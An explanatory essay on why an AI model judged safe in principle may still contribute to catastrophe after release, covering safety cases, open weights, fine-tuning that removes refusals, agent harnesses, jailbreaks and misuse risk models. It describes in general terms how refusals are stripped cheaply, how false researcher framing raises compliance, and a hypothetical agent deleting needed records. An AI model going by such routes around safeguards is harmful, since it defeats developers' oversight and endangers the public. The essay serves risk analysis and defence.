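# How an AI Design That Is Safe in Principle Could Still Cause Catastrophe After Release: Open Weights, Outside Modification and Jailbreaks

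## What does it mean to call an AI design safe in principle?

An AI design is safe in principle if it would not cause a catastrophe when left unaltered and used under the conditions its developer assumed. After release, the developer starts to lose control over those conditions. Other people may retrain the model, connect it to software the developer never saw, or find wording that gets past its refusals. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much danger this adds and whether preventing it is part of making AI safe.

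In this field, catastrophe means harm on a much larger scale than, say, a chatbot inventing a legal citation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, and serious disruption of the social and political order.

### Safety claims come with conditions

When engineers in older industries call a machine safe, they specify where it will run. They write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes this standard wording. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965.

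In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use the example of a humanoid robot to show why the environment matters. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the main protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near. A safety case for the care home is therefore of little use to the factory. McDermid and colleagues found it hard to analyse even an electric car motor once for every possible use, since it might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and a general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses.

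Buhl and colleagues apply the method to AI. The developer has to state what the system consists of, who can access it and how, which later changes the argument allows for, and when the argument expires. In their illustrative sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an automated monitor flags suspicious activity to staff. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, and for further training that uses about a tenth of the original computing power. The developer must write a new case if changes exceed those limits.

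The sketch also sets a target: the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below one in ten million. That number is conditional. Let C stand for such an event within a year, and K for the stated conditions holding for every copy of the model. Then

P(C) = P(C | K) × P(K) + P(C | not K) × P(not K)

A safety case written for the original model limits only P(C | K), the probability of catastrophe if the conditions hold. That is enough if the conditions are almost sure to hold. But if anyone can download and alter the model, the conditions will almost certainly fail for some copy. P(not K) is then close to 1, and the total risk is close to P(C | not K), the risk with altered copies in circulation. That risk may also be tiny, but the developer needs separate evidence to show it, because tests of the unaltered model do not measure it.

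### Weights, training and safeguards

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In the first stage of training, computers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network and automatically adjust the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

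Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of data, which adjusts the same weights as the original training at a small fraction of the cost. Developers use it to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant and to teach the assistant to decline dangerous requests. A trained refusal is a tendency in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned, so a person who can retrain the weights can try to train the refusal away. A stripped model is a copy without its refusals, which people who share it often label "abliterated" or "uncensored". Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard in the weights survives attempts to remove it.

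The form of release determines who has access to the weights. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on its developer's or a provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Hosting lets a company place further safeguards around the model. In describing its preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI listed trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. A classifier, or filter, is a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. A company can also monitor many conversations for patterns of abuse and close the accounts involved.

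A safety claim can depend heavily on these outer layers. In June 2026, Anthropic launched two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on the same underlying model. It judged Fable 5 safe for general use and released it to the public, with classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. It restricted Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The company's safety judgement therefore applied to the combination of model, safeguards and users.

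### What a model can do and what it will do

A model's capability is what it is able to do, while its willingness is what it will do for a particular person who asks in a particular way. A model may have dangerous knowledge but refuse to share it, or comply with a dangerous request but get the answer wrong.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case that developers can make. In an "inability" case, tests show that the model lacks the capability to do serious harm. In a "red teamed" case, the model has the capability, and people deliberately attack its safeguards to measure how hard that capability is to reach. A sound inability case holds even if someone removes all of the model's refusals, because the model still lacks the dangerous capability. A red-teamed case applies only to the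 safeguards that the attackers tested.

Inability is hard to establish, however. A poor score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the testers did not get its best work. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. It often involves a harness (also called scaffolding), which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in files while they played the card game *Slay the Spire*, Fable 5 improved three times as much as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them "with the right tools and access". A claim that a model cannot do something therefore needs to specify the harness as well as the weights.

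A safety claim also needs a point of comparison, because people can do some harm without any AI. Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than with the internet and other ordinary sources alone. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. It shrinks if similar models are already public, so it depends partly on the lag between a capability's first appearance in a hosted model and its first appearance in an open-weight one.

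### One assistant, one change at a time

Suppose an assistant answers questions in a chat window and refuses dangerous ones. It cannot take actions such as sending a message, running a program or spending money, so it is what some writers call tool AI. Its developer hosts it, filters the traffic and bans abusive accounts. The developer claims that the assistant will not contribute to a catastrophe, because it declines dangerous requests, filters and staff catch what the refusals miss, nothing happens in the world until a person acts on an answer, and tests have shown the limit of its abilities.

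In the first case, a stranger runs an unchanged copy of the weights on their own computer. The assistant refuses exactly as before, but the copy doesn't include the filters, logs or accounts. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer, nobody stops it, and the stranger can try again as many times as they like. The part of the safety claim about filters and staff is therefore no longer true.

The weights can also change while the assistant stays on its server, because some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. Bengio and colleagues place this level of access between ordinary use and full download. If the new training weakens the model's refusals, the first part of the claim fails, although the filters still operate between the altered model and its user. The limit on abilities is also in doubt, since a customer might have trained the model in the subject on which it tested poorly.

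With the original weights restored, a customer could add a harness, a program that runs the assistant's answers as commands, returns the results and asks for the next step. The assistant still only produces text, but "takes no actions" is no longer true, because a computer now runs bad answers that a reader would have ignored. The ability tests are also weak evidence of what the assistant can do with the harness, since the testers gave it one question at a time and no tools.

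A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. It leaves the developer's weights, filters and tools unchanged, but it disproves the assumption that the refusals and filters would cope with inputs unlike those in the tests. A jailbreak may work for a single request or a whole class of them, and other people can use it if the user publishes the wording.

The last condition is who uses the model. If the developer built the assistant for hospital pharmacists and checks their identities, a question about lethal doses is probably about patient safety. If the service is open to everyone, a poisoner may send the model the same question in identical words.

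In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) base a general argument on a model's lack of context. A model that writes an urgent e-mail containing a link cannot detect whether the linked page is malicious, so the only way to make it refuse all phishing e-mails is to make it refuse to write e-mails. They conclude that safety questions mostly make no sense without a specified context, that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, and that open and hosted release might therefore differ little in safety. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, accepts part of this but argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it.

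The reply is easier to defend, because Narayanan and Kapoor exempt some content that is harmful however it is used, and training the model to refuse makes sense there. They are still right about context, so calling a design "safe in principle" is incomplete unless the conditions are stated. Their doubt about the difference between open and hosted release is less convincing, because they also grant that a host can monitor queries and suspend accounts, and a host can do more than that.

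### Three routes out of the developer's control

Changes to the assistant can make a model that was safe in principle dangerous in three ways. First, after an open release, people download the weights and alter them, and they also choose the tools and the users. Second, another company or a hobbyist builds outside software, called a harness, around a model that may itself be unaltered. Third, a user jailbreaks a hosted model by changing only the input. The amount of control the developer keeps differs a good deal among the three.

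| Route | What the developer can still see | What the developer can still change | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release, then modification | Very little, since people run the model on their own machines | Future versions, which nobody has to adopt | Copies on download sites, if the sites cooperate; no copies stored elsewhere |
| Outside software around a hosted model | Requests and answers, but not everything the software does with them | Weights, filters and terms of access | The software maker's access, or the model itself |
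| Jailbreak of a hosted model | The conversation, if the company keeps it and recognises the jailbreak | Trained refusals and filters | The user's account, or the model itself; no answers already given |

If the outside software runs on an open-weight model, the first row applies to it too.

Anthropic soon used its control over a hosted model, Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model after learning of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier against the reported technique and restored access on 1 July. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that such a narrow jailbreak justified a recall.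 Whether or not the recall was justified, Anthropic could withdraw the model and repair it for every user at once because it hosted the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page notes that the company has since revised the model's biology safeguards as well.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot reliably withdraw or correct it after release. Bengio and colleagues point out that download sites can remove a model, which puts off many casual users, but that determined people can still find copies elsewhere, and that the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, its developer would be in much the same position.

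### Misuse and misalignment

Researchers usually classify AI risks by who or what intends the harm. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the system itself knowingly causing harm against that intent. They also include mistakes, in which the system does not know that its output will cause harm, and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and systems with no single one at fault. They warn that real cases can combine these categories.

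The assistant could be involved in any of these categories. A person who plans an attack with a stripped copy is misusing it. Suppose a business puts the assistant in a harness and tells it to cut storage costs, and it deletes records the business needs. If it knew the business needed them, that is misalignment. If it thought they were duplicates, that is a mistake. The definitions are also harder to apply after release, because both misuse and misalignment refer to what "the developer" intended, and a model that someone else has fine-tuned has two developers. If someone retrains a copy to attack computer networks and it then attacks them, it is acting against the first developer's intent but as the second developer intended.

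Some safeguards, such as a filter that blocks harmful cyber actions, work whether the idea for the action came from the user or the model. OpenAI strengthened GPT-6 Astra's protections against such actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment".

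## Why might a safe design still lead to catastrophe once others have it?

The argument that a release could end in catastrophe, even if the developer made no mistake in the design, has six premises:

1. The model has dangerous abilities that it does not normally use.
2. People other than the developer can reach those abilities.
3. Many people have access to the model.
4. A few of them will try to cause mass harm, or will blunder into it.
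5. Defences do not stop all of them.
6. Nobody can undo the release.

None of these six premises is far-fetched, and all of them also hold for ordinary tools such as kitchen knives if the harms are small enough. The conclusion follows only if one person could do enormous harm, or if enough people could each do a good deal of it. Much of the reasoning predates today's chatbots and grew out of a dispute over whether an AI that only gives advice would be safe.

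### The dispute over tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that warned of disaster from advanced AI. One of his criticisms, which a reader posted separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the group overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides what to do. In Karnofsky's account, both kinds of program first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed body of data. A tool then displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate these steps in almost all existing software, so Karnofsky expected that they could build a very capable general AI without the step that acts. He thought such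 a program would have no goals and no reason to trick anyone.

But if acting is one step at the end of a program, someone else can add that step. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, had made this point a year earlier in the exchange that became Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). He imagined a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks a question-answering AI what to send over the internet next to reach some goal, and sends it. The AI still only answers questions. Karnofsky thought the extension would probably be easy, though he was less sure that a program limited to sending data could achieve as much as a well-funded person. He wrote that the AI would be enormously dangerous because "it would help its user get whatever that user wanted", and he worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about someone attaching it to a runaway program.

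Both men therefore accepted that the tool was only as safe as its user, but disagreed about the remedy. Karnofsky wanted security measures to stop people from launching dangerous agents, since a reckless programmer would ignore any theory of how to make an agent friendly. Tallinn thought the theory would still help, partly by making careful developers more likely to build an agent first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, doubted that a tool would be free of goals even in its developer's hands. In an earlier essay that Karnofsky's objection quotes, he argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what to learn and which of many possible answers to give. Displaying a plan is also difficult, because the program has to select what to mention, and people have to trust any plan that is too complicated for them to check. These problems might be solvable,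 but Tallinn's point about the master program would remain.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, gives two reasons why people would add the missing step: speed and ability. If a human overseer accounts for half the time that a share-trading program takes over each decision, improving the software can at most double the speed of the whole process, so the firm has a strong incentive to remove the overseer. A program that can choose which data to examine, how long to work on a question and when to look something up will also often learn more than one that cannot, and where acting would not help, it can match the tool by not acting. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because their users want it.

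The claim about ability is open to doubt, since language models acquired much of theirs by predicting a fixed body of text. But if most of a model's ability comes from prediction, a finished tool needs only a little extra software to become a capable agent, which makes conversion even easier. The tool might even recommend its own conversion. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a person's goal makes full use of that person's resources, including the AI.

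Some researchers still hope to build AI without agency. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Tallinn's loop would work on it too. Anyone who controlled a copy could ask which action was most likely to bring about some result, take that action and ask again.

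People can also use an AI without modifying it and supply the goals and planning themselves. The computer worm Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no aims or strategy of its own, so its makers provided the planning, the intelligence and the target. People could similarly use an AI that is brilliant at particular tasks but poor at long-term planning. This requires a less capable AI, so it may become possible sooner than a catastrophe in which the AI acts alone. It would also be easier for the authorities to detect or stop, because one person can direct only so many systems at once, and conspirators have to communicate, buy things and move money.

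### Why would a safe model have dangerous abilities?

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that dangerous capabilities come with useful ones. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task.) Quantum mechanics made possible much of modern medicine, materials science and computing, but it also helped to produce nuclear weapons, and physicists could not have had the benefits without the dangerous knowledge. On this view, a system that understands the world well enough to design new treatments will also understand a good deal about how to hurt people, and only its refusals keep users from getting that knowledge.

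Nielsen thinks refusals are unstable, largely regardless of how well engineers build them. People disagree about the boundary between acceptable and forbidden knowledge, whereas "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple target that everyone can recognise. Armies will want fewer restrictions than a consumer product has, as will some open-source groups and people who object to censorship on principle. Even if nobody could strip the refusals from one company's model, another group could train a similar model without them.

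This is persuasive for the very capable systems Nielsen has in mind. It is much less conclusive for a particular model today, which may be good at writing and programming but still lack the knowledge or judgement for a biological attack. A sound inability case for such a model would defeat the argument by refuting its first premise, however many people downloaded the model.

### Many people, and a few who would do it

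In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make from household materials. Secrecy would have failed, because other scientists would have found the same method. Bans on the materials would have come too late to save many cities. Bostrom reasons that a person picked at random has a small chance of wanting to use such a bomb, whether from hatred, delusion, a plan for extortion or curiosity, so among enough people somebody almost certainly will. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too the "apocalyptic residual".

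Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That is far worse than the tens of thousands of deaths that count as a catastrophe in AI safety cases. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

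He also describes a trade-off between how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Suppose five moderately skilled people need a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device. Terrorism would become a much worse problem, but most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use the year to make a disease that kills billions, one success anywhere would be catastrophic. So the number of people with access matters most when each attack is limited in size, and for the very worst attacks even a few people may be too many.

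There is historical evidence that some people have such aims. Nielsen recounts the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including people with scientific training. Its leaders moved from predicting an apocalypse to trying to start one, and repeatedly attacked people with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people and injured or sickened thousands, which was far less harm than they intended. The case shows that organised groups do sometimes want mass death, but also that money, followers and scientists were not enough for this one to achieve it. Nielsen worries that advanced AI would make people who already have this intent more capable of carrying it out.

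### An invented example with numbers

The following made-up figures show how the premises combine. A model has 100 million users, and each year one in a million of them tries to use it to cause mass harm. Safeguards stop 99% of these attempts, and 1% of the people who do get help succeed.

| Each year | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 100 | 100 |
| People who get help | 1 | 100 |
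| Expected number of disasters | 0.01 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one disaster | about 1% | about 63% |

In symbols, the expected number of disasters is

D = N × a × (1 − s) × q

where N is the number of users, a is the share who try in a given year, s is the share of attempts that safeguards stop, and q is the share of helped attempts that succeed. The chance of at least one disaster is about 1 − e^(−D). With D equal to 1 this comes to 63% rather than 100%, because some years would have two or three disasters and others none.

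Safeguards that stop 99% of attempts reduce the expected harm a hundredfold. But a 1% yearly chance of disaster is still 100,000 times the limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues use in their sketch of a safety case. If that yearly chance stayed the same, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10% after ten years and more than 50% after seventy.

The number of users is the only one of the four inputs that is easy to find out, except for an open-weight model, where it is uncertain because the developer cannot count copies. Nobody knows what share of people would try. Most who say they want to would never start, and a model that made success look likely might tempt people who otherwise wouldn't try. Testers can estimate how often safeguards fail, but only against the attacks they think of. The success rate is the hardest to estimate, because there have been so few attempts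 on this scale. Since the formula multiplies its inputs, the errors multiply too. If the share who try, the share who get past the safeguards and the success rate could each be ten times higher or lower, the expected number of disasters with safeguards could be anything from 0.00001 to 10 a year. The formula shows which facts matter, but it cannot produce a forecast until someone measures them.

The 63% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that whether one succeeds has no bearing on whether the others do. That assumption is doubtful in at least three ways.

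One reason is that jailbreaks spread, so safeguards can fail against many attempts at once. Suppose attempts at misuse would cause an average of one disaster a year without safeguards. If safeguards independently stop each attempt with 99% probability, the average falls to 0.01 disasters a year. The average is the same if they stop every attempt in 99 years out of 100 and none in the remaining year, when working instructions for evading them are all over the internet. But a year with two or more disasters is then about fifty times as likely.

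Success may also depend on something that all the attackers have in common. The 1% could be the chance that the plan works for anybody, rather than the share of attackers who are lucky or skilled enough. In that case, without safeguards, the expected number of disasters is still 1 a year, but the chance of having any falls from 63% to 1%, and if the plan works, all 100 attackers succeed. Much of the disagreement about this argument is over whether the success rate describes individual attackers or the plan itself. People who think that the obstacles are individual, such as skill and patience, should expect a large number of users to produce a disaster eventually. Extra users add little if nearly everyone fails for the same reasons, such as difficulty with laboratory work or materials.

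Finally, Bostrom expects a successful attack to inspire imitators by making the idea familiar, though it would presumably also prompt a crackdown.

The example includes some attackers who would have succeeded without the model, so the marginal risk is smaller than the total. It also leaves out accidents, which would increase the risk. For instance, an AI might design a cheap fusion generator without anyone noticing that the design also makes bombs easy to build.

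### Could defences stop the few who try?

Society has defences besides the safeguards on a model. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, police can infiltrate groups, and hospitals can prepare for outbreaks. Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that societies mostly allow new technology and deal with problems as they appear, and that this has worked for thousands of inventions. He agrees that it will keep working in the short term, but he doubts that societies will adapt fast enough, because institutions change slowly and experts can badly misjudge a sudden change. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

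Several writers have asked whether good AI could defend against dangerous AI, usually in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that powerful, well-behaved systems would fail to do this in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust a good AI with the powers it would need, and defenders have limited resources. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient society would be enough. The other options he sees are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or handing the defence to friendly systems that would not accept human correction. He thinks governments and companies are unlikely to adopt them.

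Byrnes is concerned with AI that nobody controls, but Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about AI that does exactly what its owner says. Herd argues that developers will probably build AGI that follows orders, because this is easier than giving it good values and because people in charge like power. Preventing everyone else from building one would be risky and perhaps bloody, so the first owners may hesitate. If they do, the number of owners grows until one of them orders an AGI to hide, improve itself and attack. If whoever attacks first usually wins, each owner has a reason to attack early, and the least scrupulous owners will be the most willing to do so.

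A commenter on Herd's post argued that if a first strike could defeat everyone else, the first owner could use the same advantage to stop others from building AGI at all. Herd agreed that the abilities are the same, but replied that decent owners might wait to use them until a worse owner acted. He also revised his forecast, and now thinks the first owners would probably try to prevent the spread. The argument therefore depends on a period in which many people own such systems and attackers still have the advantage. Herd accepts that a handful of governments might avoid catastrophe for a while, as the nine nuclear powers have so far, but doubts that a growing number could.

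Unlike a system with bad goals of its own, which is dangerous until engineers learn to build a better one, a perfectly obedient system is dangerous for as long as it exists, because its owner may change or be replaced by somebody worse. Restricting access reduces the number of possible attackers, but it also concentrates power in the few who have access, and a dictator with an obedient AGI is a different kind of catastrophe. Premise 3 is therefore not an argument for giving such systems to as few people as possible.

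### What would it take to reverse a release?

Bostrom compares research to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." This is close to literally true of model weights once they are on thousands of private computers. A developer can still withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

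However, a danger can pass without anyone undoing the release. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, and one closes when protection becomes good and cheap enough to keep the damage tolerable. If a model helps with computer attacks by finding flaws that defenders then repair, its value to attackers may fade within months or years. Knowledge of how to make a disease more dangerous could stay useful for much longer. The irreversibility of a release therefore matters most where defences improve slowly.

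Bostrom's proposal for biotechnology closely resembles the case for hosting AI models. Governments could have a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA for users, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Users would still get their DNA, and the companies could refuse an order or close an account.

### Three objections

**Defenders' advantages may not prevent a catastrophe.** Most users are harmless, and defenders will often have better models and more computing power than a lone attacker. Better defence lowers each attempt's chance of success, and if that chance falls far enough, the number of attackers hardly matters. But being outnumbered matters less to an attacker who needs to succeed only once. And if AI improved attack and defence equally, each attempt would be no more likely to succeed than before, but more people could make one.

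*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a 2025 post, argues that the people who run a defensive AI must obey laws that attackers ignore, so the "good AI" that the computer scientist Yann LeCun relies on may not be allowed to stop the bad one. This handicaps private defenders, but it handicaps governments less because they can give their police and armed forces powers that others lack. LeCun's argument is strongest for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws first, and weakest for disease, where a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than an infection takes to spread.

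**The six premises also apply to every other dual-use technology.** Cars, fertiliser and chemistry textbooks all have dangerous uses, many owners and a few owners who mean harm, and nobody can recall them. Read as yes-or-no statements, the premises therefore can't show that a technology threatens catastrophe. The scale of the harm and the difficulty of causing it also matter. A car attack kills a few dozen people at most, so even frequent attacks fall short of a catastrophe, and nuclear weapons need material that is very difficult to produce. Advanced AI could differ from both because anyone can copy it for almost nothing and a single model may help with many kinds of harm. Whether it does depends on how much help it gives and whether the need for equipment and materials still limits what attackers can do.

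In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, and warns against relying too heavily on governance as the cure. His warning has some force, because a general defence in Bostrom's paper would require real-time surveillance of everyone. A government could do great harm with that power, and a small, speculative risk would not justify it. Limits on releasing a few very capable models would be a much smaller burden, so they need less evidence to justify them.

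**Alignment work may hurt as well as help.** In this debate, alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developer intends. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe several ways alignment work could backfire. A company may release a model because its safeguards look better than they are, and users then find ways round them. A system may also become safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit, because other people bear most of the harm from an accident or attack. And if the person an AI obeys has bad intentions, making the AI more obedient makes things worse. Nielsen adds that alignment is a kind of safety the market supplies anyway, since customers want controllable products, and that it therefore speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities.

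In the invented example, the same safeguard can lower or raise the risk, depending on whether the company would have released the model without it. If it would have, a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts reduces the expected number of disasters from 1 a year to 0.01. If the company releases the model only because the safeguard looks good, the number rises from roughly zero to 0.01. Guest and colleagues are confident that alignment work is very beneficial overall, provided that institutions guard against these effects. They recommend that outside auditors examine high-risk systems, that governments consider limits on open release of the most powerful models, and that developers keep the ability to change or withdraw a system that turns out to be more dangerous than they thought.

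## What can outsiders change once a model's weights are public, and can that be prevented?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its refusals at little cost, and can also try to teach it new skills. Researchers know less about how much dangerous skill outsiders can add and whether a developer can prepare the weights so that tampering fails.

### What the developer cannot take back

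A downloaded copy of a model comes without the filters, logs and account checks that protect a hosted one, because those are separate programs on the company's servers. A developer can publish a filter with an open-weight model, but anyone who downloads both can leave the filter off. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, argues in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that such filters are still worth supplying, because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and other companies can build them into products.

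Licence terms are also weak protection. Meta's terms ruled out military use of its open-weight models, but people in China allegedly used them for military purposes anyway (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show how much control a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on the company's own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. Later that year it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is now downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If gpt-oss-120b had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a better version, but the faulty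 copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

The UK AI Security Institute notes that a safer replacement can at least make the old model obsolete sooner. This probably works well for ordinary users, who have little reason to keep the old one, but not for someone who wants it because of its flaws.

### Why refusals come off easily

Refusal training comes after a model has acquired most of its knowledge, and it uses far less data than the earlier training. It changes how the model responds to a dangerous question, but mostly leaves the knowledge needed to answer it in place. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describe fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A little more training can bring those abilities back. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's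 internals could determine whether it refused a request.

Removing a model's refusals costs little. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues spent less than $200 to reduce the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to about 1%. The same year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used a company's own fine-tuning service to remove the safety behaviour of its hosted commercial model, which took ten training examples and a few dollars. Larger models take more effort, but researchers have since removed refusals from one with a trillion weights. Most people could not run a model that size at home because the hardware is expensive, but they could use it over the internet if somebody with the hardware offered it as a service.

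People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. A law firm might fine-tune an open-weight model on its own contracts to improve its drafting, and end up with a model that is more willing to answer dangerous questions. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss such changes. The firm may then offer its clients an assistant, believing that the original developer's safeguards still work. According to Casper and colleagues, compressing a model to run on cheaper machines or merging it with another model can also weaken refusals.

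### How stripped models behave

Most people never need to remove refusals themselves, because others have done it and shared the results. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". This count of labeled models probably includes many small or outdated ones and several versions of the same model, and it does not show how many people use them or for what.

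Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, calls them censorship and told Stokel-Walker that stripping a model merely turns it into "an answering machine". Many users of stripped models probably do have harmless reasons, such as writing crime fiction. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agreed that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but saw a difference between that and offering the finished product to everyone. This difference matters for the previous section's argument about numbers, because even if removing refusals took a week of skilled work, one upload would give the stripped model to people with no skill.

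In a pilot test published in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of technology, measured the effect of stripping. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two of the 27 were stripped models that other people had made and shared. Each prompt asked for help with some form of terrorist activity. The user admitted wanting to cause harm in some prompts, gave no reason in some, and claimed to be a researcher in others.

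Models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user asked for the same thing as a researcher. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all responses, about a third gave an attacker meaningful help beyond an ordinary web search. In 15% of responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it.

These results suggest that stripping matters most for people who would not think to lie. Falsely claiming to be a researcher raised compliance from 17% to 42%, and the stripped models complied only a little more than twice as often as that. The comparison is rough, because the 17% and 42% are averages over many models and the pilot included just two stripped ones. Unaltered open-weight models were not always laxer than hosted ones. The two safest models in the pilot were Anthropic's Claude, which is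 hosted, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi.

The pilot probably understates what a persistent user could get from an ordinary model, since each prompt was a single question with no follow-up and no jailbreak. It also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on the organisation's list. However, a model that complies doesn't necessarily give competent help. Removing refusals can make a model worse at other things, so a modified model that agrees to everything may give more wrong answers than the original would have given if it had agreed. The loss in quality seems to depend on how carefully someone removes the refusals, and a well-funded team can avoid most of it.

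### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models usually reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests, which does little to predict how it would behave after someone retrained it. As OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore retrained the model to make it as dangerous as they could, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

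The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests of ability held steady. The team then trained copies for biology and for cybersecurity. The biology training covered answering specialist questions with a web browser and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, the team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are puzzles where the player must break into a deliberately flawed program. They then tested the model on harder challenges of this kind and on simulated computer networks.

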